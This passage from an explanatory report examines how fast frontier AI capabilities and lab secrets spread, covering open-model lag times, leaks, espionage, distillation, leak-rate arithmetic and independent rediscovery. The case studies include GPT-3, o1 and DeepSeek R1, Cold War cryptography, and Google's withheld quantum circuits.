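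The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and a little over seven months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where people choose which answer they prefer, it was 12.4 months. That difference fits Epoch's warning that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than most of these figures.

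The memory calculation is also optimistic for models that reason at length. Some average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch estimates that text of this length would increase the working memory needed from under 7 gibibytes to 15. By the same arithmetic, the card could then hold a model of only about 25 billion weights. Users can run larger models by moving part of the work off the card, but those models answer much more slowly.

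Epoch's list of findings showed no newer estimate in late November 2026, so the figure predates all the 2026 models described above.

### GPT-3 and its successors

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model's weights. Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of a comparable model, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as equal to GPT-3 if its benchmark results were within 2% of GPT-3's, and OPT-175B barely met that standard.

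Followers knew a great deal because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper described the model's design, training process and settings. Cottier estimates that having all the settings saves about 8% of the compute cost of a replication. OpenAI did not release the training code or the finished dataset. He estimates that the lack of public code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

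Cottier attributes most of the delay in matching GPT-3 to the cost of compute and the shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. He estimates that total compute, including experiments and failed runs, cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B two years later. He is 85% confident that no academic group or very small company built a publicly known model like GPT-3 on its own in those two years.

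DeepMind and Google already had the machines, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In his judgement, they had not known that such a model would be so useful, or that making it larger would bring predictable gains. The GPT-3 paper showed this, and both soon built their own models. Smaller groups could read the same paper but could not afford to build such a model.

These conclusions rest on nine language models, and Cottier warns that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. He also left out leaks and spying, which did not seem to have played a part.

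### o1 and DeepSeek R1

Open models took less time to match the next generation, GPT-4, but still more than a year. On WeirdML, a test that asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, the first open model to match it was Meta's Llama-3-405B, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and a capable open model of the same type, DeepSeek's R1, appeared only four months later.

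OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that results improved with more of this training and more time on each question. It kept the training recipe secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but had to find out which rewards would produce the same behaviour.

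A fairly simple method was enough for DeepSeek to catch up. Its paper on R1 describes rewarding the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which software can check. The model developed long chains of reasoning without human examples to imitate. DeepSeek then added a small set of worked examples to make the reasoning easier to read. Whether DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's outputs is disputed.

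The extra training took relatively little compute because DeepSeek already had a strong model, V3, to start from. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that the total for the May 2025 version of R1, including V3, was 4.0 × 10²⁴, about a fifth more. A developer without a model like V3 would have needed enough compute for both stages.

An open model of the same kind took four months to appear, but that model, the first R1, had still not caught up on WeirdML. The updated R1, released five months after the full o1, scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 142.7 for o1.

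Some of the ability reached cheaper hardware almost at once. In January 2025 DeepSeek also released a model of about 33 billion weights, trained on R1's outputs, that fits on an RTX 5090. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released in September 2024, had scored 60%, and the full o1 scored 75%.

### The time before release

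Most of these studies measure the lag from the date a developer releases a model, although the developer has usually had it for some time. OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company therefore had some version of o3 for almost four months, and perhaps longer, before customers did. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

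Gopher stayed private for longer. DeepMind dates the model to December 2020 but published its paper a year later. Rethink Priorities estimates that the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

These cases cannot give a reliable average because outsiders know only the dates companies choose to disclose, unless a law requires companies to report models they use internally. Still, counting the time before release could change the estimates a lot. If a developer has a model for four months before release and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the capability has been out of general reach for ten months.

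The calculation leaves some models out because Epoch AI can score only those with enough public test results. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, is listed in Epoch's data as unreleased and has no index score.

### Rivals with closed models

Rivals usually match a developer's new capability well before an open-weight model does. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on the Capabilities Index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. All three scores are well within one another's margins of error. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released just before these models, scored 148.2.

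The older cases show the same pattern. DeepMind had Gopher 16 months before Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on the index by the end of March 2025, about two months before the updated R1 came close to it.

All three companies may have been working on similar models for months, so near-simultaneous releases don't show that one learned from another. Models with equal index scores may also differ in how good they are at a dangerous task. Still, the close release dates and scores make it risky for a developer to assume it will have a capability to itself until open-weight models catch up. Other closed developers may have it within weeks, and each decides separately who can use it. If they all restrict access, the capability may stay out of general use until an open-weight model reaches it, but the restrictions will do much less to limit its use if one company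 sells it to anyone with an account.

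## How secrets leave a company: staff, theft and copying from outputs

A rival that catches up within months may have discovered the leader's methods independently or obtained some of them from the leader. Employees talk or change jobs, spies and hackers steal information, and customers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

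A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's security standard for weights prohibits copies on laptops from level two upwards. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are much more scattered. In a RAND study from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and found that these insights are held in code, design documents, messages, slides for executives and the memories of staff. The same training recipe may exist in several of these forms, so an engineer could still describe it to an outsider even if the code is secure.

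A method is also easier to steal than a model's weights because it may fit in a single sentence. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, so copying them out is difficult, though possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't count on its best ideas being hard to steal. Customers can also infer some insights from the product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that letting a model work at length before answering was worth trying, but a subtle change to training may leave no visible trace.

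RAND's five security levels are meant to stop attackers of widely differing ability, and each level includes the measures of the ones below it. In its 2024 study of weights, RAND judged that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's supporting software, while the best-resourced states would have more than an 80% chance. The 2026 study adapts the levels to insights.

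| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions for protecting insights | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic device security and monitoring | Minimal |
| 2 | Individual professionals with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, staff training, exit procedures | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
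| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, encryption between compartments, limits on travel and remote work | Large enough to change how the company operates |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, hardened and isolated sites, no one working across the most sensitive compartments | Severe |

The main defence is to divide the work into compartments, so that staff see one part and not the rest. This also hinders research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. At level five, a company might have to ban remote work, restrict researchers' travel and house them on site. The specialists largely agreed that strong measures are needed against states and that these measures would slow research, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks.

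Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies will tend to choose too little security. A company that adopts a measure that slows its research by 10% may be at a disadvantage against its competitors, even if the country would benefit from all of them adopting it.

Leading laboratories seem to fall short of the security levels designed to stop states. The December 2026 Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes a named source from the same report, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices. She thinks neither has fully reached level three. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient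 against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

These ratings are for weights. Each insight level includes the requirements of the corresponding weight level and adds to them, so a company that has not reached level three for its weights has not reached it for its methods either.

### Staff who move or talk

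Researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads from one employer, or one country, to another, as Toner told the Senate committee. A company that stops a departing employee from taking documents still can't take back what the employee has learned. The specialists RAND consulted ranked human sources as the most serious threat, including both recruited spies and employees who accidentally give something away in a conference talk or at a party.

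In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders describe what Buck learns from talking regularly to people at frontier companies. Most tell him only what their employer would approve of, but occasionally a researcher volunteers what seems to be an important proprietary detail. He also gets good gossip about one company from friends at another.

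OpenAI has tried to limit how much its staff discuss secret work. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, the company introduced a policy called information tenting in the summer of 2024, which greatly reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms. Staff working on the o1 reasoning model had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

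The o1 case gives a rough idea of how long a major method can stay private. Buck and Anders trace the project back to at least November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released a model. DeepSeek's open equivalent followed four months later, so OpenAI had about 14 months before anyone could download a similar model. It is unclear how much tenting contributed, since the policy began more than halfway through that period. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method, which would mean it underestimated the value of its own secret.

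### The arithmetic of leaks

Tenting reduces the number of people who could leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, provides a simple formula for how much that number matters, which he devised to show that a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is:

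yearly leak rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats this as a constant rate. The secret's half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having leaked, is then ln 2 divided by the rate. If 1,000 people know a secret and p is 0.001, the rate is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 0.632, and the half-life is 0.693/0.632, or about 1.1 years. Such a secret would have roughly a 70% chance of lasting seven months, about the time open models take to match closed ones.

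The value of 0.001 is only an illustration. Grimes's estimates of p are much smaller, from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the half-life in years for each value.

| People who know | p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,400 | 57 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 34 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last column shows a flaw in the formula. A probability can't exceed 1, so the calculated half-life never falls below 0.69 years, however many people know. If 5,000 people each leaked independently with a yearly probability of 0.001, the true half-life would be about seven weeks. In *Reader Comments* on the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) criticized both the equations and the values of p. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* presents a later version of the model that better handles groups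 that change in size but keeps the same formula for the yearly rate.

The values of p are a bigger problem. Grimes derived them from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's (NSA) PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that. For the number of people who knew each secret, he used very broad headcounts, such as all 30,000 NSA employees.

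Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that a sample of exposed secrets leaves out the secrets that people kept, which would make p too high. Counting an institution's whole staff as knowing the secret makes p too low. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, the estimate of p would be 100 times higher, and the half-life of a secret shared by 1,000 people would fall from 170 years to about two. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. A company therefore can't use the table to predict how long its secrets will last, but the table shows why reducing the number of people who know them is so effective.

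Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, an AT&T technician described the company's cooperation with the NSA, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof years later. This objection is weaker for AI methods, because a rival can test a leaked idea on its own machines without having to convince the public.

Leaking is probably also more common in AI companies than in the cases Grimes studied. Snowden took great personal risks, while a researcher may pass on a method just by accepting a better-paid job. An AI company would be very unusual if it lost only one employee in a thousand to rivals each year.

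Swire (2015) argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets are becoming harder to keep. He focuses on intelligence agencies, whose secrets might once have lasted 25 or 50 years. According to Alston Privacy, his reasons are the power and reach of modern computing, the libertarian outlook of many IT workers and changes in intelligence work. Swire advises agencies to assume that a secret will leak and to plan for when it does.

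The first two reasons probably apply to AI companies too, but they need to keep their secrets for much less time. A half-life of three years would be a serious problem for a surveillance programme meant to stay secret for decades, but good enough for a training method that rivals will rediscover or improve on within a year.

### Espionage

In January 2026 US prosecutors won the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, a law against stealing trade secrets. Toner writes that the defendant, a Chinese national named Linwei Ding, systematically copied large amounts of confidential information while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of it was about Google's AI chips, and this information would be of limited use to anyone without access to an advanced chip factory.

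Ding was an employee, so defences aimed only at outside hackers would not have stopped him. His conviction came more than two years after the copying, and although prosecution may deter other thefts, it can't make the information secret again.

Outsiders have also stolen information. Besides the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages, Toner cites an April 2026 attack on Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. The hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training advanced models. Even a developer with excellent security can therefore lose valuable information through a supplier.

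None of the thefts Toner lists involved the weights of a frontier model. That is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, since a state that succeeded would have strong reason to keep quiet. Claims of wholesale theft are no better supported. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. If that were true, Chinese developers would have had less reason to copy from the outputs of American models.

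### Distillation

A developer needs only a customer account to distil another company's model, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, such as Google's Gemini Flash models. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of service.

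OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attempts by Chinese companies in early 2026. In what Toner calls the most detailed report, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and alleged that they had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. The figures depend on Anthropic's judgement of which exchanges were meant for distillation.

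The copier mainly gets training data. Good data is scarce and expensive, so answers from a stronger model can speed up some stages of development or make them unnecessary. But the copier does not get the weights or a full account of how the original model was built, and it still needs a model to train, computing power and engineers. Toner says it is unclear from public information how much distillation helps Chinese companies.

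Distillation also makes catch-up times harder to interpret. Buck and Anders point out that open models have probably relied on it heavily, so a small gap in ability may hide a larger gap in methods. If the leader kept its best model for internal use, a follower that relied on distillation would lose a source of data and might fall further behind.

A developer selling access to a model can look for suspicious accounts, but stricter checks also block honest customers. Toner warns that a narrow campaign against distillation could make US companies less competitive and draw attention away from hacking and insider theft. She prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and monitoring for misuse.

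Distilling a model in violation of its terms of service is a breach of contract, but it is unsettled whether distillation also counts as taking a trade secret. Toner thinks it could if the copier effectively recreates a competitor's training data.

### How much the secrets are worth

These protections are worthwhile only if the secrets give a company a real lead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that they would soon be decisive. Until about 2022, he argued, laboratories had published nearly everything, so rivals could build good models from public research. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing and were working on ways to keep improving models when internet text for training ran short. He estimated that the resulting secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. US export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

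He also thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he guessed that only dozens needed the key details of any particular breakthrough. He cited quantitative trading firms as an example. People in the industry had told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's entire advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. The leak formula also implies that smaller groups keep secrets longer. At p = 0.001, cutting the number who know from 1,000 to 50 raises the half-life from 1.1 years to 14.

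Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Buck's median guess is that an employee's private information would be about as useful to him as getting public information and rumours 2.5 months early. Employees he asked gave similar answers. His main evidence is that open models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He accepts that there are a few important exceptions, including the training method behind o1 and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between model size and data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew those laws before DeepMind published them.

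Buck's estimate of 2.5 months can't refute Aschenbrenner's claim because the two estimates measure different things. Buck asks what would help a well-connected safety researcher, and he considers the exact mix of training data unimportant for that purpose. A rival with a large cluster might pay a great deal to know that mix, especially if better data explains much of the recent progress.

The size of the lead is a better test. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would require a secret lead of two years and a hundredfold advantage four years. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth about as much as doubling the compute. Most estimates for 2026 put open models four to eight months behind, which is much closer to a twofold advantage than a tenfold one. Distillation may make the lead look smaller than it is, but the effect would have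 to be large for the real advantage to be tenfold.

The short lag is consistent with what Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024. He warned that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and he expected the gap between laboratories to widen only if they kept their secrets. But rivals would also have stayed close if there had been little to leak, or if they had discovered the same methods themselves, so the lag alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

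Buck and Anders agree that secrets may matter more in the future. If one company's AI systems began to speed up its research, it could pull ahead, feel less pressure to release its models and share less with outsiders. Being two months behind could then make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

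## Independent discovery and the clue that a thing is possible

Even without a leak or a hack, a laboratory can lose a secret if a competitor discovers the same thing independently, which better security can't prevent. Competing laboratories may make the same discoveries because they work on similar problems with similar tools and read the same published research. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, separately found weaknesses in encryption.

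The first team to solve a problem can make independent discovery more likely by revealing that it succeeded, even if it gives no hint of the method. Others may give up early or never start if they don't know whether a solution exists, and the news removes that doubt. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, the Google researcher Gidney (2026) gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. DeepMind had a similar advantage after the GPT-3 paper, as did DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1, although both companies also learned something about the methods.

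### Cold War precedents

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. It paid three young physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience to produce a design of military value. They could use only unclassified information and had basic computing and technical support. The work ended in April 1967 after three person-years. Officials have redacted much of the experiment's summary report, but the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

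The physicists never built the weapon, and they didn't have to obtain the nuclear material, which is the greater obstacle for most countries. They also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible. The experiment suggests that by the 1960s, secrecy about the design could hold back a capable team for a few years at most. It can't show how much longer the physicists would have needed without knowing that others had succeeded.

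Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in a classified paper that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different one in 1974. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ did not make its work public until 1997.

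The idea of public-key cryptography therefore stayed secret for about six years, one of the two methods for about four, and the other for about two. The Americans received no clue from GCHQ, so they clearly made the discovery independently. Diffie and Hellman's paper described the kind of system that RSA later provided, but left open how to build one. The RSA team found a way within about six months, whereas GCHQ's mathematicians had known of Ellis's result for three years before Cocks solved the same problem. A clue seems to lead to a solution much faster when many people receive it.

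Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how small changes to the input affect the output, stayed secret for much longer. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew of it, and IBM agreed to keep quiet because the technique would work against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM found it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

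The published standard contained a clue, because IBM had designed parts of the cipher to resist the attack. Outsiders noticed that these parts looked unusual, and some suspected the NSA had planted a weakness. They had little reason to see the design as a defence against a new kind of attack, because they didn't know one existed. The secret probably lasted longer because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. AI developers have far more competitors working on the same problems.

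### How often people find the same software flaw

Three histories are too few to estimate a rate of independent discovery. Data on software flaws come closer to providing one, because researchers have records of hundreds or thousands of flaws, sometimes with the dates when different people found each one.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) drew on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven*. RAND estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year.

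Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

The studies differ partly in what they could observe. RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a flaw that a second government found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the software's maker. They also studied popular products that many people search for flaws, often for a reward, whereas RAND's collection held flaws that skilled specialists had found and turned into working attacks. The flaws in RAND's collection are probably harder to find. The chance of rediscovery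 thus depends heavily on how many people are searching the same software.

If the rates were constant, RAND's 5.7% a year would give a half-life of almost 12 years, and the figure from Herr and colleagues would give three to four years. This conversion is rough, because a constant 5.7% would also imply an average life of about 17 years, far above the 6.9 years that RAND measured.

Both datasets end in 2016, before language models could find serious flaws, so neither shows the current rate of independent discovery. AI has probably raised that rate, since thousands of people can now run the same model on the same code, and each run is likely to turn up the same flaws. The size of the increase is uncertain, partly because defenders also use these tools, and attackers can no longer find a flaw that defenders have already fixed.

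### Google's zero-knowledge proof

In 2026 Google announced a discovery about how a large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, but tried to keep the method secret. This cryptography protects web traffic and authorises Bitcoin payments. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, the attack would need more than a thousand logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the record in July 2026 was just under 100. People who run vulnerable systems still need to know how large a machine the attack requires, because replacing the encryption takes years.

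Around mid-2025, Gidney found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack tenfold. He meant to publish it, as he had published similar work before, but others questioned whether that was wise. Gidney estimated a chance of between 10% and 50% that a machine capable of the attack could exist within years. If one did, some companies might not have replaced their encryption in time. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack would need and withhold the circuits, the lists of operations that a quantum computer would carry out.

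The result appeared on 31 March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long it takes. A second version used more qubits and fewer gates. Either could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had engaged with the US government, and urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

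Google also wanted outsiders to be able to check its figures, because an unsupported claim about breaking Bitcoin could damage confidence in the currency even if it was false. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has information with a certain property without revealing the information. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Someone secretly enters two numbers into a public program that adds them, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

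In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit. The public program ran it on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. To stop Google from choosing easy tests, the program generated the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit. The circuit covered only point addition, which the full attack repeats 28 times and which accounts for most of the computing resources it needs. The circuit was allowed to fail occasionally because the attack works if most of the additions are correct.

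The proof revealed two features of the design, which Babbush and colleagues considered unsurprising because other recent work shared them. It also revealed the size of the circuit, which defenders needed to know but which gave anyone hoping to match Google an exact target.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the program behind it. On 17 April Trail of Bits published a forged proof of a circuit that appeared to beat Google's and to use no Toffoli gates. One error in Google's program let an invalid instruction perform an operation without adding to the count. Another let the circuit erase information, as a real quantum computer can't. Google corrected the program, and the errors did not affect its scientific claims.

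### How others matched the result

In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson had doubted from the start that the secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. A commenter on his post recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on conventional encryption but withheld the details, and someone else worked it out within a week.

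André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published an open design of similar size at the start of June, two months after Google announced its circuits but withheld the designs. His design, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

He had not seen the circuits, but he had read the Google team's earlier papers. Point addition depends heavily on multiplication, and four months before the announcement the team had published a more compact way to multiply, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that he and his colleagues knew anyone could apply that method to point addition, and did not expect the secret to last the year. Circuits for many purposes use the same basic parts, so hiding one result requires hiding related results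 too.

A much larger group then went further. *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (The Block, 2026) reports that on 30 May the company Eigen Labs launched ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve point addition, using the checking software that Google had released with its proof. More than 100 people took part, many with AI agents that proposed and tested changes. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, so lower was better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score fell from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion by 26 July. Google's better circuit would have scored 2.993 billion.

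| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 |

The contest set a somewhat easier task than the full attack requires, because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points to be added. Long and colleagues therefore built the adapted version in the last row. It still has fewer qubits and gates than either Google circuit, but they do not claim to have formally beaten Google, since the groups count some resources differently.

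The contestants used general-purpose AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with people steering them. The task suited this approach because a program could score every attempt. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents complemented human judgement, so the result is not evidence that AI could have found the circuits alone. The contestants also built on open work, including a technique that a member of the Google team had helped introduce.

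Other researchers were developing similar tools for their own purposes. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed circuits and a separate program checked them. The eight tasks included modular inversion, which had required the most resources in many earlier point-addition circuits. The search found a new design that substantially improved the trade-off between qubits and gates. A team with such a tool might have come close to Google's result without trying to match it.

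### Whether the secrecy backfired

Bischoff's article in *Scientific American* concludes that Google's secrecy backfired. It says that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days and that the first version of the proof could support false claims. But Gidney credits Schrottenloher with being the first to match the circuits, almost exactly two months after the announcement. Trail of Bits mentions an open paper on modular inversion that appeared within days, but that was only one part of the problem, so two months is the better figure.

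Gidney, who had supported the experiment, now thinks Google should have published the solution. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts attention, which could increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold in a field as small as quantum computing. He describes the public contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper. He also points out that a proof reveals who holds the secret, so if machines able to run the attack already existed, criminals or hostile states would know whom to threaten.

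The timing is some evidence that the announcement helped. Google's multiplication technique had been public for four months without anyone publishing a matching circuit, and a match came two months after people learned that one existed. But this is one case, and Schrottenloher might have found the design anyway.

The secrecy clearly failed, but it is less clear that it backfired. If Google had published the circuits, others could have started improving them at once and might have reached the July results sooner. The proof let defenders learn what resources the attack would need while the method stayed private. But no machine could run the circuits, so two months of privacy did little to protect anyone. Trail of Bits adds that withholding the details makes it harder for other researchers to build on the work, and that a proof can't replace eventual disclosure.

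Aaronson had compared Google's decision with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction would need and did not publish the result. The cryptography and security specialists he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that decades of experience favoured publishing, even if it alarmed people who still used vulnerable systems.

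An AI training method may stay secret longer than Google's circuits did. Anyone with an ordinary computer can test a point-addition circuit, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take an expensive run. A rival therefore needs compute as well as the clue that the result is possible. But DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1, so the extra protection may be small against well-equipped companies.

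### Combining leaks and rediscovery

A secret that can leak and that others can also discover will not last as long as either risk alone would suggest. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that 1,000 people know a secret and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year. Grimes's formula put the half-life at 1.1 years, but it understates the risk in large groups. Adding up the individual risks gives about one leak a year and a half-life of ln 2, or 0.69 years. Rivals, meanwhile, have an even chance of discovering the same thing within two years. If the two risks are independent and constant, their rates add, which gives the combined half-life T:

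1/T = 1/0.69 + 1/2

T is 0.51 years, or about 6.2 months. The table repeats the calculation for a secret that only 50 people know, and for one that rivals have an even chance of finding within two months. Google's circuits stayed secret for two months after the announcement, though one case isn't enough to establish a half-life.

| People who know | Leak half-life | Combined, if rivals' half-life is 2 years | Combined, if rivals' half-life is 2 months |
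|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 years | 6.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 50 | 14 years | 21 months | 2.0 months |

Restricting the secret to 50 people more than triples its half-life when rivals are slow, but adds only about 11 days when they are fast. Even perfect security could not extend the half-life beyond the time rivals need to make the discovery themselves. A company should therefore consider how close its competitors are before it accepts security measures that slow its own research.

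The risks are often not independent. A rumour that a method exists may be too vague to count as a leak, but rivals can learn from it where to look, and the secret then ends sooner than the formula predicts. The same happens if a second company finds the method and keeps it quiet, because its employees can now leak it too.

Some secrets are also easier to leak and to rediscover than others. A short, simple idea in a popular research area may come out within weeks, while a difficult one in a neglected area may last for years, as differential cryptanalysis did. The estimate of about six months would then be too low for a secret that has already lasted a year, since it is more likely to be one of the difficult ones.

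## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

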